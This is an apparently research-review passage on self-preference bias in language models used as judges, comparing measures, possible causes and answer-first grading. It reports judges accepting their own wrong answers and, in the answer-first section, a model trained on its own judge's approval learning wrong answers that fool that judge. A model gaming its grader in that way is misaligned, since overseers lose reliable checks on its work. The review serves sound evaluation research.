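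The result held up under several checks. Adjusting for the order of the answers left the average bias at 1.22. When the judges ranked answers to 100 of the questions without any scoring criteria, the average was 1.26. Showing the models' names on 200 questions reduced the average slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15. Averages for individual medical specialties ranged from 0.91 to 1.54, varying much less than those for individual judges. Longer answers generally ranked higher, rising 1.31 places for each doubling in length, but Answer Rank Bias compares verdicts on the same answer, so a preference for length shared by all the judges can't produce this bias.

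The bias was about half as large in conversations as on single questions. The same eight models each played the doctor in 200 consultations, with another model as the patient, and then ranked one another's performance after two, four, six and eight turns. The average bias was 0.57, 0.53, 0.62 and 0.61 places respectively, with no clear trend. GPT-5.6 Sol's bias averaged 0.89 places over the four lengths, compared with 2.94 on single questions, so a judge's bias on one task is a poor guide to its bias on another.

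A model's raw win rate can also change a lot during a conversation for reasons unrelated to bias. The panel ranked Qwen 3.5 122B first after two turns and last after eight. Its win rate by its own verdicts fell from 72.6% to 29.9%, while its rank bias fell only from 0.62 to 0.41. Claude Opus 5 improved as the conversations went on, and its win rate rose from 51.6% to 88.4%, even though it scored its own work more harshly than the outside judges did at every conversation length.

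The outside judges' rankings, which serve as the comparison, could themselves be wrong. If GPT-5.6 Sol's answers are better than the other seven judges ranked them, part of its measured bias of 2.94 is good judgement. Ratings from physicians could settle this, but the researchers had not finished collecting them. Each model answered each question only once, and each judge ranked the answers only once, so the confidence intervals don't include the variation between repeated runs.

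### Replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's

None of these measures shows whether a judge that backs its own wrong answer would have backed any wrong answer. A lenient judge would do both. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, addressed leniency by dividing one error rate by another:

ratio = share of its own failures that the judge passes / average share of unrelated models' failures that it passes

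A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. The judges checked outputs against one requirement at a time, such as whether a program would pass a particular test, and running the program gave the correct verdict. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, GPT-5 had a ratio of 20.15, with a 95% interval of 16.57 to 24.58. On IFEval, which tests simple instructions such as avoiding commas, its ratio was 1.47, with an interval of 0.48 to 2.53. That interval includes 1, so the IFEval data are compatible with no self-preference.

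The ratio of 20 is weaker evidence of self-preference than its size suggests. GPT-5 judged 97% of the programming tests correctly, so it passed very few of the other models' failures, and dividing by that small number makes the ratio large. Its own failures also came from different tests than theirs did. A model that misreads a problem when it writes the code will probably misread it again when it checks the code, and will then pass its own failure without favouring itself. Pombal and colleagues report that self-preference persists when they control for difficulty, but the ratio alone doesn't control for it.

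The answer swap by Roytburg and colleagues does control for difficulty, because the question and the judge stay the same. In the harder version of the bus problem, the judge first compares its own wrong 17 with another model's correct 11, and the researchers record the probability that it picks 17. They then replace the 17 with a third model's wrong answer, say 14, and record the probability that the judge picks 14. If the two probabilities are the same, the judge is bad at this problem but isn't favouring its own answer.

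Their reason for concentrating on the judge's wrong answers comes from splitting overall bias into two parts. Let *A* be the share of questions on which the judge's answer is the better one. Let *L* be the probability that it picks its own answer on those questions, and *I* the probability that it does so on the rest. Then

raw win rate − *A* = (1 − *A*) × *I* − *A* × (1 − *L*)

The first term is the share of all comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer although it is worse, and the second is the share in which the judge rejects its own answer although it is better. The two can cancel. With *A* = 80%, *L* = 95% and *I* = 20%, both terms are 4 points, so the overall bias is zero even though the judge picks its own answer in a fifth of the comparisons where that answer is worse.

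The corrected measure compares *I* with the same probability for other models' worse answers:

excess = probability of picking its own worse answer − probability of picking another model's worse answer

The researchers reproduced four earlier studies, including *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, *Beyond the Surface* and the news-summary experiment by Panickssery and colleagues. Across 37,448 queries, the correction removed an average of 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the findings remained statistically significant. The table shows the range of outcomes. AlpacaEval is a set of open-ended instructions, and the last two rows cover news summaries. The third column is the second column minus the fourth.

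| Judge and task | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Excess | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 42.1% | +23.3 | 58 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AlpacaEval | 43.5% | 20.6% | +22.9 | 324 |
| Qwen2.5 72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 34.1% | +20.0 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MATH500 | 49.7% | 40.3% | +9.4 | 29 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 35.5% | 35.2% | +0.3 | 145 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, MMLU | 18.7% | 31.3% | −12.6 | 210 |
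| GPT-4, CNN/DailyMail | 49.2% | 67.0% | −17.8 | 59 |
| GPT-4, XSum | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 | 104 |

Llama 3.3 70B picked its own wrong answers on MMLU more than half the time. It picked other models' wrong answers about two thirds as often, and the 23.3-point difference is a large bias toward its own answers. Llama 3.1 8B picked its own wrong answers about a third of the time, but it picked other models' wrong answers just as often, so that rate isn't evidence of self-preference.

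The 89.6% is an average of percentage reductions, and a reduction can exceed 100% when the excess is negative, as with Llama 3.2 3B. Averaging the raw values gives a similar result. Without the four rows for GPT models on news summaries, which the 89.6% also appears to leave out, the probability of picking the judge's own worse answer averages 38.8% and the excess averages 4.8 points. But that probability doesn't measure only bias, because a judge that always guessed would pick its own worse answer 50% of the time.

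A judge may still be biased even if its result loses significance. The excess for Qwen2.5 7B on MATH500 is 9.4 points, but with only 29 questions the result just misses the 5% threshold (*p* = 0.051). Of the 54 combinations of judge and task in the full results, 28 have a significant positive excess, while 21 have an excess of zero or less. Chance alone would make about three of the 54 significant if no judge were biased.

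The replacement summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, which could explain why GPT-4 seemed to prefer other models' work. They came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all newer than GPT-4. The researchers accepted a replacement if a different model, GPT-5.2, judged that it lost to the same opposing summary as GPT-4's did, but two summaries can both lose to a third without being equally good. This problem is smaller on maths questions, where both answers are wrong, although one mistake can still be more convincing than another.

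To check the matching, the researchers compared how often the judges and their replacements beat the same opponents, and found a correlation of 0.85. They also tried a stricter match on MATH500, MBPP+ and MMLU, keeping only replacements that reached the *same* wrong answer as the judge. Averaged over the three tasks, the excess was 13.5 points for Llama 3.3 70B, 11.8 for Qwen2.5 32B and 7.9 for Qwen2.5 72B, and zero or negative for the other eight judges. Agreement with the final answer therefore can't account for the excess in these three large judges, and something in their own working or wording also made a difference.

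The correction reverses the conclusion about model size in *Beyond the Surface*. Roytburg and colleagues reused that study's released answers and gold judgements. Against Llama-3.1-70B, Qwen2.5-0.5B picked its own answer in 49.8% of the cases where that answer was worse, as guessing would, and its excess was −0.2 points. The excess was −2.3 points for the 3B judge, 3.3 for 7B, 9.2 for 14B and 11.9 for 32B. So the smallest judge had the largest DBG score because it couldn't judge, and the larger ones had small scores partly because the times they wrongly preferred their own answers were offset by the times they wrongly preferred the other model's.

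### Whether reasoning before the verdict helps

Most of the judges so far gave a verdict without reasoning first. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* also had five of them reason step by step before the verdict, and their harmful rates fell on all three tasks. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell from 56.9% to 19.3% on MATH500, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 73.4% to 68.5% on MMLU. Models trained for long reasoning usually did better still, but they were different models judging different answers of their own, so that comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning.

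A lower harmful rate could mean less favouritism or better judging. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the answer swap on the same three tasks, with five judges reasoning step by step. With reasoning, the excess was lower in 11 of the 15 combinations of judge and task. On MMLU it fell for all five judges, although the researchers describe a rise in their summary. On MATH500 it rose for three of the five, including Qwen2.5 14B, for which it went from −2.8 to +18.4 points.

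The results for Llama 3.3 70B on MMLU show why the swap matters. With reasoning, the model picked its own wrong answers 68.2% of the time, slightly more than the 65.4% without it. Its excess still fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, because it also picked other models' wrong answers more often. Reasoning made this judge less partial to its own answers but not more accurate. The comparison is rough because the run without reasoning used 58 questions and the run with it used 591.

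### Weighing the 2026 results against each other

One 2026 study found self-preference in all eight of its judges, while another found that most of what is measured as self-preference has other causes. The studies used different models and tasks, and their measures leave different explanations open.

| Measure | What it compares | What else could explain a high figure |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful rate | The judge's wrong answer with a correct one | The question is too hard for the judge |
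| DBG score | The judge's verdicts with a panel's | The judge guesses, or the panel has its own tastes |
| Answer Rank Bias | Different judges' ranks for one answer | The judge guesses, shares its answer's mistakes, or is right when the panel is wrong |
| Excess after an answer swap | One judge's treatment of two worse answers | The judge's own answer is the better or more convincing of the two |

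Random ranking can be ruled out as the explanation for some of the judges in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*. A judge that ranked eight answers at random would give its own an average rank of 4.5. If the outside judges ranked that answer 7th, this would look like a bias of +2.5, and if they ranked it 2nd, like a bias of −2.5. Qwen 3.8 27B would show its measured bias if it ranked at random on one question in eight and agreed with the outside judges on the rest. Qwen 3.5 122B would have to rank at random on about one question in three.

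Guessing cannot explain the two GPT judges' bias towards their own answers. The outside judges placed GPT-5.6 Terra's answers at 3.6, so random ranking would have moved them down, but Terra ranked them more than two places higher. The outside judges placed GPT-5.6 Sol's answers at 4.7, so entirely random ranking would have produced a bias of only 0.2 places, but the observed bias was 2.94.

Sol's Answer Rank Bias could still reflect a different kind of inability. Suppose Sol has a mistaken belief about a drug. It will put the mistake in its answer, miss it when judging, and mark down answers that contradict it. The outside judges won't do this unless they share the belief, so the difference counts towards Sol's Answer Rank Bias. But Sol would overrate another model's answer just as much if it contained the same mistake, which the answer swap can detect and an outside panel can't.

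The story-ingredient experiment also used 2026 models but showed almost no self-preference. After accounting for quality and strictness, Chae and colleagues estimated that judges gave their own selections only 0.003 extra points on the seven-point scale, with a 95% interval of −0.05 to 0.06. That estimate excludes two judges that gave almost everything the same few scores, and including them raised it to 0.181 points. A judge that hardly distinguishes between selections will appear to overrate its own if other judges think those are poor, so an inability to tell selections apart can look like self-preference here too.

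This result could differ from the clinical one for at least two reasons. The story ingredients had no writing style for a judge to favour, whereas the clinical answers were full texts. The story judges also scored one selection at a time, while the clinical judges ranked eight answers side by side. Pombal and colleagues found much stronger self-preference when judges compared two outputs than when they assessed each separately. Because the studies differ in both ways, we can't tell from these two studies which difference matters.

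Results from another medical benchmark support the clinical study's finding that GPT judges stand out. Pombal and colleagues calculated their ratio for twelve judges on HealthBench, which assesses medical chat against requirements written by people. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, at 1.54, while two Claude models were at 0.90 and 0.93 and two Llama models were lower still. The correct verdicts came from a vote of five models, so this check has some of the same weaknesses as an outside panel. The results also suggest that self-preference isn't universal, because several judges were harder on their own outputs than on others'.

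Much of what earlier studies measured as self-preference was probably difficulty in judging hard questions, though some judges probably do have a real bias. The size of that bias in current models is uncertain. Most of the judges that Roytburg and colleagues tested date from 2024 or earlier, and the larger ones tended to have more excess self-preference. None of these studies applied the answer swap to judges as recent as those in the clinical study.

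The clinical rankings already allow a partial version of that test. For each question, one could take another model's answer that the outside judges ranked about the same as Sol's and check where Sol ranked it. If Sol also ranked those answers nearly three places higher than the outside judges did, its bias would not be specific to its own answers.

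## Why judges favour answers like their own

Suppose a judge answers 17 to the harder version of the bus problem, then prefers a candidate's 17 to the correct 11. The judge may have recognised the text as its own. It may have found the text predictable, meaning that it gives the words a high probability. The text may be written in a style like the judge's, or the judge may agree with the conclusion because it reached the same one. Only recognition depends on who wrote the text, because an answer from another source can also be predictable to the judge, match its style or reach the same conclusion.

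A model's own answer usually has all four properties, so comparing it with another model's answer can't separate their effects. A test has to change one property and keep the others as fixed as possible.

| Explanation | Answers the judge would favour | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition | Those it takes to be its own | Keep the text and change what the judge believes about its author |
| Predictability | Any that it finds probable | Compare its own and other models' answers that are equally predictable |
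| Style | Any written the way it writes | Reword the answer and keep the conclusion |
| Agreement | Any that reach its own conclusion | Change the conclusion and keep the author and style |

### Recognition

One explanation, from Panickssery and colleagues, is that judges recognise their own answers. In separate prompts, they asked each judge which of two news summaries was better and which one it had written. GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time against summaries by two other models and by people. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on examples from 500 articles to identify their own summaries. The models' accuracy rose above 90%, and their preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with it. Training on one news dataset also raised accuracy and self-preference on the other.

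The researchers checked whether training had simply made the models better writers, but judges slightly preferred the summaries the models had written before training. To test whether the training procedure itself had created the link, they also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. Those models fit the same linear trend as the others, which the researchers took as support for their explanation.

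A general rise in confidence could also explain the result. Both scores are averages of the model's confidence in its choices, and the recognition training made the models more confident. The scores could therefore move together even if neither affected the other. The researchers describe their evidence as initial and say it doesn't prove that recognition causes preference.

Later controls weakened the evidence from summaries in particular. Roytburg and colleagues replaced GPT-4's and GPT-3.5's own worse summaries with worse summaries from other models, and both judges picked the replacements more often than they had picked their own. The replacements may have been better written, however.

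Telling a judge who wrote an answer can change its verdict, even when the information is false. Panickssery and colleagues showed judges pairs of summaries with the authors' names swapped. On one of the two news datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 then preferred the summary labelled with their own name. There was no clear change on the other dataset or for Llama 2. The effect was clearer in the story-ingredient experiment by Chae and colleagues. Judges gave their own selections a mean score of 5.16 out of 7 when the selections were correctly labelled and 4.60 when they were attributed to another model. Other models' selections averaged 5.09 when falsely labelled as the judge's own and 4.52 when correctly labelled. The label therefore changed the mean score by more than half a point, while real authorship changed it by less than a tenth of a point.

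In ordinary grading, the judge isn't told who wrote each answer, so it would have to recognise its own from the text. In the clinical rankings described earlier, the bias fell slightly when the models' names were shown, but it should have risen if recognition were the cause. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* calls the effect an affinity for the model's own output rather than recognition.

### Predictability

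A language model gives each token (a word or part of a word) a probability based on the text before it. Perplexity summarises these probabilities for a whole text. For a text of *N* tokens with probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ,

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*)

Perplexity is 2 if the model gives every token a probability of one half, and 10 if it gives every token one tenth. Lower perplexity means the text is more predictable to the model. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model because it was generated by choosing tokens to which the model gave high probability.

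*Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024) proposes that judges favour their own answers because they over-reward low perplexity, meaning text they find predictable. Eight judges were tested on Chatbot Arena, a set of 33,000 conversations in which people had compared answers from two models. GPT-4 had the largest bias. It picked its own answer in 94.5% of the pairs where people preferred that answer, and in 57.5% of the pairs where people preferred the other one.

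To look for the cause, the researchers grouped pairs of answers by their difference in perplexity and compared the judge's picks with people's picks in each group. They could do this for six judges, all small open models from 2023. Four of the six favoured the answer with lower perplexity, meaning the more predictable one, more strongly than people did. At a given perplexity difference, those four behaved much the same whether or not one of the answers was their own. The other two, Dolly and StableLM, didn't fit the pattern. Llama 2 and Llama 3 models, tested as judges of answers that other models had written, also responded to perplexity more than people did.

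This is good evidence that a judge can favour text for being predictable, even when the judge didn't write it. The evidence is weaker for GPT-4, which had the largest bias but wasn't in this test because OpenAI didn't provide the probabilities needed to calculate perplexity.

Perplexity also depends on several things. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) point out in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that some text is predictable to almost every model. Most judges assigned higher probability to short, conventional solutions from Llama 3 models than to DeepSeek's long solutions, which often backtrack. An answer that ends in the conclusion the judge expected will tend to have lower perplexity than one that doesn't. A judge that favours the more predictable answer may therefore be responding to its phrasing or to its conclusion.

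Perplexity leaves much of a judge's behaviour unexplained. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) studied judges comparing answers in different languages and found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between perplexity differences and preferences. Squaring these correlations shows that perplexity differences account for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preferences. Even at the same perplexity difference, the judge was more likely to pick an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

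Chae and colleagues raise a different objection to the familiarity explanation. Each of their judges had its own pattern of choosing story ingredients, so its own selections should have been the most familiar to it, yet they found almost no self-preference. But the ingredients came from a shared pool, and a judge may tend to choose certain sentences without finding their wording any more predictable. A stronger objection is that familiarity can't explain why a label changes the score of identical content.

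### Style against conclusion

If judges respond to style, rewording an answer without changing its meaning should reduce the bias. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen and colleagues had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite both answers in a pair in the same style. The DBG score, which compares a judge's verdicts on its own answers with a panel's, fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B and from 3.3 to 1.4 for the 70B version. Part of the drop may come from the measure itself, because rewriting could bring the two answers closer in quality, and guessing inflates the DBG score less when the answers are close.

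Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, tested judges on multiple-choice questions with known answers about long stories and articles. The judges read each text and compared two answers, each made up of a chosen option and a short reason for it. The researchers focused on pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong and the other model's was right. On these pairs, a judge was more likely to prefer its own answer if it also identified that answer as its own in a separate prompt, with a correlation of 0.63.

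They then had another model replace two words in the judge's answer with synonyms, and judges became less likely to prefer their own wrong answers. The table gives figures for four judges that the researchers added as a check. The recognition figures cover all pairs, and the last column covers only pairs where the judge was wrong.

| Judge | Identifies its own answer, before and after | Picks its own wrong answer, before and after |
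|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 46.2% → 42.8% | 39.4% → 36.1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 76.2% → 72.9% | 71.7% → 68.6% |
| Kimi K2 | 67.0% → 65.9% | 71.2% → 67.8% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 8.3% → 7.1% | 73.2% → 66.5% |

Thirty annotators compared 500 original answers with versions altered by synonyms and found no difference in quality. The synonyms also affected a judge's assessment much less when the judge hadn't written the original answer. So small details of wording do affect how a judge assesses its own answers.

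Whether they matter because of recognition is less clear. Mistral Small rarely identified its own answers, yet it preferred its own wrong answer more often than the other three did and responded most to the synonyms. A second test, on programming tasks, points the same way. Mahbub and Feng had another model restyle the judge's faulty code without changing what it did. Against GPT-3.5's correct code, Llama 3.3 70B then chose correctly 54.5% of the time, up from 22.7%, while its ability to recognise its own code stayed at about 14%. (The percentages suggest that there were only 22 such problems.)

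The researchers then had the judge paraphrase the *other* model's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's style. The judge recognised its own answer more often and preferred its own wrong answer more often, although the researchers had expected this more thorough rewrite to remove more of the bias. They conclude that when the styles match, the judge picks the answer it agrees with, and that it does the same when asked which answer it wrote.

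That interpretation also casts doubt on what recognition tests measure. A judge asked whether it wrote the 17 or the 11 can answer correctly by solving the problem again and choosing 17. The correlation of 0.63 could then arise because the judge answers both questions by choosing the answer it agrees with, without recognising its own work. But the paraphrase result also has a weakness. A judge that has misunderstood the story may weaken the correct answer while rewriting it, and the human quality check mainly covered the synonyms.

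Mahbub and Feng also set the two influences against each other. They paired the other model's correct option with an explanation by the judge, and the judge's wrong option with an explanation by the other model. The three larger judges then became more willing to choose the correct option, while the two smaller judges moved further towards their own wrong option. The researchers take the larger judges' shift as a sign that stronger models favour their own writing. But larger models may just write more convincing explanations, which would account for both results without any favouritism.

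### Agreement with strangers

A judge that favours agreement should treat another model's 17 much as it treats its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, looked for this by measuring how similarly two models answer multiple-choice questions. Two accurate models will agree often just because both are right, so their measure, called CAPA, subtracts the agreement to be expected from accuracy alone:

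CAPA = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often two models with given accuracies would agree if their mistakes were unrelated. If two models each get 80% of four-option questions right, they would both be right on 64% of questions and make the same mistake on about 1.3%, so their chance agreement is 65.3%. If they actually agree on 80%, CAPA is (0.80 − 0.653) / (1 − 0.653), or about 0.42. The full measure uses the probability each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice.

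Nine judges then accepted or rejected free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without reference answers. The more a model's answers to the multiple-choice versions resembled the judge's own, the more of its free-text answers the judge accepted, with an average correlation of 0.84. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B accepted 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model in the same family, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on the multiple-choice versions, at 51% against 41%.

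Better models tend to be more similar to a good judge, so accuracy could explain part of that correlation. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65 for all nine judges, and was generally lower for larger judges. These figures don't show whether the judge accepted more of the similar models' mistakes or rejected fewer of their correct answers. Either would happen if the judge compared each answer with its own.

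Lu and colleagues measured the mistakes directly. They tested 37 models on nine benchmarks covering logic, mathematics and factual knowledge, and had models check solutions by themselves, by relatives in the same model family and by unrelated models. The prompt called every solution a student's answer, and the judge reasoned before its verdict. Their main measure, verifier gain, shows how much a judge would help by filtering a model's answers:

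verifier gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − solver's accuracy

Suppose a solver is right 60% of the time, and the judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, the judge accepts 66, of which 54 are correct. That makes the accepted answers 82% accurate, a gain of 22 points over the solver's 60%. If the judge instead accepts 60% of the wrong answers, the gain falls to 9 points.

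Models gained least from checking their own solutions and, in the stronger families, most from having an unrelated model check them. Judges that were better at solving the problems accepted a larger share of the wrong solutions written by themselves or related models, and a slightly smaller share of those written by unrelated models. Extra training in reasoning widened this difference. In the two Qwen families where the researchers could compare models before and after such training, the trained models solved more problems but accepted more of their own mistakes.

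A judge may favour answers like its own because it misses the mistakes in them, rather than out of favouritism. A model that checks its work while solving a problem will correct the mistakes it can see, and it is likely to miss the remaining ones again as a judge. Phrases that suggest checking, such as "wait" or "let me check", appeared in 96% of Qwen3 models' solutions and 73% of DeepSeek models' solutions, compared with 1% to 2% for the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models.

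In a more telling analysis, Lu and colleagues looked only at judges checking other models' solutions. They used a separate model to turn each solution into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content, and measured how close two models' solutions were. Judges accepted more wrong answers from models whose solutions resembled their own. The judges had written none of these answers, so authorship can't be the cause. The researchers found an effect in the same direction when they instead used the probability that the judge gave to each solution, after correcting for how predictable each solver's text was to judges in general.

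Other studies also found that judges favour models from their own family, whose answers resemble theirs. Pombal and colleagues found that judges were more likely to pass a failed output if it came from a model in their own family than if it came from an unrelated model, even when a program could check whether the output had failed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, judges favoured answers from the other model in their family about as much as their own.

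### Whether the judge is using its own answer as a standard

If the bias comes from agreement, a judge uses its own answer as a standard even when that answer is not in the prompt. If the correct answer to a problem is 11 but the judge would answer 17, it will mark down 11 and accept 17, whoever wrote them. Removing names from the answers will do little, because their conclusions will still match or contradict the judge's own. Using a different model as the judge will help only if that model makes different mistakes.

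The evidence supports the prediction about other models' answers well. CAPA is especially useful here because it is calculated from multiple-choice answers, which have no writing style to compare. But the CAPA result is a correlation across pairs of models, and models that choose the same options may have similar training data and therefore write alike too. The embeddings that Lu and colleagues used are more clearly limited because they represent a solution's wording, method and conclusion together.

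Agreement is a weaker explanation when a judge compares its own wrong answer with a correct one. In the stricter answer swap by Roytburg and colleagues, where the replacement reached the same wrong conclusion, three large judges still favoured their own text. Their average excess preference was about 11 points, compared with about 10 when the conclusions didn't have to match, so agreement seems to explain little of this preference. The comparison is rough because the wider set of replacements also includes answers with the same conclusion.

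Judges also respond to features of an answer that have little to do with agreement. *From Calculation to Adjudication* (Stephan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) found that judges of mathematical solutions tended to favour the stronger model even when its answer was wrong. Simple features of the text, such as its parts of speech, were enough to predict 70% to 75% of the verdicts.

Even where agreement is the cause, the judge may be following the candidate's steps rather than comparing the final answer with one it worked out itself. It might reach the line where three more passengers got on and see nothing wrong because it misreads the question the same way. The verdict is the same in both cases, and none of these studies distinguishes the two processes. Lu and colleagues do report that judges helped more on Sudoku and logic puzzles, where checking a solution is much easier than finding one, than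 on factual questions, where checking takes the same knowledge as answering. This fits the idea that a judge depends most on what it already believes when it has no independent way to check.

A judge's preference for answers that agree with its own can't be removed entirely, because the judge has to rely on some belief about what is correct. Mahbub and Feng argue that the realistic aim is to stop it relying on that belief too heavily. Using a different model as the judge may become less effective as models improve. Goel and colleagues found that the mistakes of more capable models overlap more, so two strong models from different companies may give the same wrong answer.

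## Having the judge answer before it grades

A judge can also make too little use of what it knows, as GPT-4 did on the elementary maths problem from Zheng and colleagues, which it could solve but misjudged. In the problem, a customer buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45, for a total of $280. GPT-4 had to judge two candidate answers, $115 and $295. It correctly calculated the subtotals as $100, $90 and $90, but added them up to $295 and declared the second answer correct. It seems to have used the wrong total from the prompt instead of doing the addition itself.

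According to Zhou, a judge given only a candidate answer scores how plausible it looks, and many wrong answers look plausible. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered the 1,319 test questions in GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and then judged its own answers. It accepted 65% of the wrong ones. Judging the same answers, Llama-3.1-8B accepted 48% of the wrong ones, Qwen3-14B 57% and Gemma-3-12B 76%. A panel of three judges from different model families, which passed an answer only if all three accepted it, still accepted 44% of the wrong ones.

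Answer-first judging gives the judge an answer of its own to compare the candidate with.

### From a maths prompt to a general procedure

In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested two ways of having the judge answer first. LLaMA-13B and Vicuna-13B answered ten maths questions, and GPT-4 compared the two answers to each question in both orders, giving 20 verdicts. The researchers counted a failure whenever GPT-4 called a wrong answer correct. GPT-4 failed 14 times with the ordinary prompt and 6 times when told to solve the question step by step before comparing the answers.

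GPT-4 often repeated the candidates' mistake in its own solution because the prompt already contained both candidates' answers. The researchers had GPT-4 answer each question in a separate call and put that answer into the judging prompt as the reference answer. This reduced the number of failures to 3.

These counts come from an early version of GPT-4 and only ten questions, so they are now mainly of historical interest. The drop from 14 to 6 is large even for such a small test, but the difference between 6 and 3 could easily be chance. If the 20 verdicts were independent, two equally good prompts would differ by at least that much about 45% of the time. The counts also leave out correct answers that GPT-4 rejected, so they can't show whether the reference made GPT-4 too strict.

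Some later judges adopted the idea. The judge for Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, writes its own reference answer before it analyses the two responses. *JudgeBench* (2024) tested GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's prompt on pairs of answers to difficult questions. GPT-4o judged 75% of the maths pairs correctly, but only 51% of the pairs that tested knowledge.

Most ready-made judging software doesn't have the judge answer before it grades. Gozel examined the default judge settings in eight widely used evaluation packages and found 24 for tasks where a judge could sensibly commit to an answer in advance, but none made it do so. Thirteen supplied a reference answer. Nine had the judge work through the problem step by step with the candidate answer already in view, and all nine share a typing error, which shows that they derive from a single prompt.

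### What happened when a small judge had to answer first

Zhou had Qwen3-4B judge the same kind of candidate answers using four versions of the procedure. The answers came from Qwen3-4B after training that rewarded it for answers its own judge accepted, which had made its wrong answers more convincing.

| How Qwen3-4B judged | Wrong answers accepted | Candidate answers, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|
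| Scored the candidate | 90.6% | 1,319 |
| Scored it after an instruction to recompute the answer | 71.9% | 128 |
| Wrote its own answer first, with the candidate visible | 1.2% | 128 |
| Solved the problem without seeing the candidate | 1.0% | 1,319 |

The recompute prompt in the second row told the judge to solve the problem itself and to reject the candidate if it was uncertain. In the third row, the judge saw the same candidate but had to write its own answer on a line before comparing the two. The candidate passed only if its final answer matched the one on that line. The last row used the same matching rule.

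About 90 of the 128 candidates were wrong, so 1.2% probably represents a single accepted wrong answer. One acceptance in 90 gives a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 6%, still far below 71.9%. The last row is more precise because it covers about 1,050 wrong answers. The judge also accepted 97% of the correct answers in that test, so it hadn't simply become stricter.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary judge, because the training had favoured answers that could fool it. But the difference was already large before the training, when the ordinary judge accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers and the judge that solved the problems without seeing the candidate answers accepted 1.2%. When Zhou instead used the second judge's verdicts as the training reward, that judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers.

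Llama-3.1-8B gave a similar result. Zhou measured its discrimination, the share of correct answers it accepted minus the share of wrong answers it accepted. This is 0 for a judge that accepts both equally often and 1 for a perfect judge. Llama's discrimination was 0.08 when it scored the candidates. When it had to answer first, its discrimination was 0.91 and it accepted 3.5% of wrong answers.

The procedure also worked on another model's mistakes. In two runs, similar training had made Gemma-3-12B's wrong answers more convincing. Qwen3-4B accepted 62% and 64% of these answers when it scored them, but 0.5% and 1.0% when it solved the problems without seeing the answers.

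Code is harder to judge this way because two correct programs can look very different, so the judge can't just compare final answers. Zhou had Qwen3-1.7B write 16 programs for each of 120 LiveCodeBench problems. Judges scored the programs either directly or after sketching their own algorithm, and Zhou used the scores to select a program for each problem. Zhou then calculated how far the judge's pass rate for the selected programs exceeded the share that passed hidden tests.

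| Judge | Excess when scoring directly | Excess when sketching a solution first |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 58.8 points | 63.7 points |
| Qwen3-4B | not reported | 30.8 points |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.8 points | 22.7 points |
| Qwen3-14B | not reported | 22.5 points |

For the 8B judge, answering first reduced the excess by 15 points, with a 95% interval of 6 to 24. Without selection, its excess fell to zero, but it may still have made errors, because false acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in a pass rate. When Zhou required a complete program instead of a sketch, the results were similar, at 66.4 points for the 1.7B judge, 23.1 for the 8B and 19.7 for the 14B.

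Zhou concludes that answering first hurts the 1.7B judge, whose own solutions are mostly wrong, and helps every larger one. Only the 8B judge's figures directly support the claim about larger judges. Zhou gives no direct-scoring figures for the 4B and 14B judges, so their lower excess may mean only that larger models judge code better. The evidence of harm is also weak. The 1.7B judge's excess rose by only 5 points, with no interval reported. On the problems where the judge had finished its own solution, the excess was 56.2 points, slightly below the original 58.8.

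### Why the false acceptance rate has a ceiling

Zhou explains the low rates on maths with a short proof. Suppose a candidate answer is wrong, and the judge accepts it only if its own answer is the same. To accept it, the judge has to give that same wrong answer, so it has to be wrong too. It can't do this more often than it gets such questions wrong:

false acceptance rate = P(judge gives the candidate's wrong answer) ≤ P(judge's answer is wrong) = 1 − *s*

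Here *s* is the judge's solve accuracy on the questions the candidate got wrong. On the first version of the bus problem, a judge that answers 17 rejects the candidate's 11, and so does a judge that wrongly answers 14. Only a judge that also answers 11 accepts it. The ceiling doesn't limit false rejections, so a judge can stay well below it and still be inaccurate.

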